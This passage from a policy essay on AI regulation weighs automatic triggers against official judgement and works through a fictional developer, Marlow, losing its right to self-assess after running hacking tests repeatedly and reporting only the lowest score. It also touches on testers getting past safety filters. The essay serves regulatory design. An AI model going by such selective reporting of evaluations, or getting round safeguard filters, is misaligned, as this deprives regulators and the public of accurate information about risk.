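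In practice, the people who write the rule often become reluctant to see it applied. The Basel Committee added its amber zone three years after publishing the test. The UK has proposed that failing an attribution test should have no automatic effect until 2031, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI shortly before they were due. Eleven days after OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical, it promised to revise the framework that would have required a halt. Mandatory exclusion from Medicare follows a conviction, but in Pfizer's case the convicted company was a subsidiary that had nothing to lose from exclusion.

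Some of these changes were justified because the tests or certifiers were not ready. Still, a legislature should expect pressure to soften any automatic rule before it first applies, especially if its consequences are severe.

An automatic trigger needs something officials can measure. For AI, that would mostly mean procedural failures, such as a skipped test, a late report or scores that an outsider cannot reproduce. Schuett and colleagues note that specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. A developer could file every report on time and still underestimate the danger, so a regulator would also need the power to act on its own judgement.

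Trying to remove every cliff would be a mistake. *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen 1995) shows that the best penalty sometimes jumps as the harm increases, once the model includes the costs of careful trials and false convictions. In the example, the best fallback changes from one that costs 6 to one that costs 30 when *p* passes 0.60. A regulator that chooses wrongly near that point loses little, since the expected loss is about 30 either way. But the choice could cost the developer 24 more, so it will fight hard over small differences in the evidence.

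This suggests treating added safeguards and holds differently. A breach of procedure can trigger added safeguards automatically, because adding them by mistake does little harm. An official should decide whether to impose a hold and explain the decision.

### A worked design

Suppose a law let approved developers use their own tests to decide which tier of safeguards each model needs. A fictional developer, Marlow, has this permission and sells two models that run on its own servers. Marlow Lite is older, and a government institute tested it for hacking ability before its release. Marlow Pro is more capable, and only Marlow has tested it. A third model, Marlow Next, is still in training.

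The regulator discovers that Marlow ran its hacking tests on Pro several times and reported only the lowest score, which was just under the threshold for the higher tier. It revokes Marlow's permission to do its own cybersecurity assessments. Marlow can still assess other risks, though the regulator checks whether the same staff ran those tests.

The law sets out the tiers in advance. It requires developers to keep the next tier's filters built and tested, and to name a substitute for every model on sale, in case they lose permission to assess their own risks. The regulator chooses the assessor, and a fund that all developers pay into covers the assessors' fees.

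| | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow Lite | on sale unchanged; the old assessment stays valid for 180 days | the assessor checks the old test records | a new outside assessment is due, or the higher tier applies |
| Marlow Pro | on sale with the higher tier's filters | repeat tests decide whether to lift the filters, keep them or order a hold | the assessor retests the model with its current safeguards |
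| Marlow Next | training continues under tighter security; no release and no internal use except testing | the assessor tests a partly trained version | release is possible after a full outside assessment |
| The permission | revoked for cybersecurity | Marlow and the assessor begin testing the same versions | returns on probation if their results agree |

On day 1, the filters apply to Pro automatically because misreporting a test is a listed breach. The regulator doesn't have to show that Pro is dangerous. If the regulator guesses that *p* is 0.20, the expected loss, using the earlier figures, is 14 with filters, 20 with no action and 30 with a hold. Marlow passes blocked requests to Lite, which the institute found could not help with serious attacks. Companies doing legitimate security work can apply for an exemption.

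Lite stays as it is because the institute's results don't depend on Marlow's honesty. The 180 days are shorter than the EU's nine months for certificates because people keep finding new ways around AI safeguards.

Marlow can continue training Next, because stopping would require positive evidence of danger. *Certified Safe* lists the possibility that a company uses an unapproved model inside its own business among the main challenges for approval schemes, and the ban on internal use closes that gap. Delaying a product that nobody has bought yet also causes little loss. If the loss is 5 units and the delay prevents all 100 units of harm, the delay is worthwhile once *p* is above 0.05.

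By day 30, the assessor has repeated the tests on a stored copy of Pro and tried to get past the new filters. If the results lower *p* to 0.05, the regulator lifts the filters, because the burden of keeping them would outweigh the harm they prevent. If *p* stays near 0.20, the regulator keeps them. If *p* rises to 0.70, the regulator can order a hold, publish its reasons and move customers to Lite. Because the filters give some protection in the meantime, the regulator can give those customers a few days' notice.

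The assessor may be late because so few people can do this work. If so, the filters stay on, but the delay cannot justify a hold. If Marlow refuses the assessor access, the hold applies automatically. These rules keep Marlow from losing a product because of the assessor's delay and give it no reason to obstruct the tests.

By day 180, Marlow and the assessor have tested the same versions for five months. Marlow regains permission to assess its own risks if their scores differ by less than a margin that the regulator published on day 1. Otherwise, outside testing continues for another 90 days and then the comparison is repeated. The assessor keeps some of its tests secret so that Marlow can't prepare for them. Publishing the margin in advance and keeping some tests secret would avoid two weaknesses of the comparison at Boeing. During the first year of probation, the regulator would repeat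 some of Marlow's tests without warning.

Losing the permission would hurt Marlow but not threaten its survival. Marlow would have to wait for an assessor before each release, and competitors could use that time. A second breach would extend the revocation to every kind of risk.

The 180-day period is hard to set because the assessor could not gather enough results in a much shorter one, and Marlow could miss a whole generation of models during a much longer one. The probabilities are guesses, so regulators should use them only to compare the options. If a small change in *p* would change the decision, it is usually better to run another test.

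The design would fail for Pro if Marlow had published Pro's weights. The regulator's remaining power would be to keep Marlow Next off the market until the outside assessment was complete.
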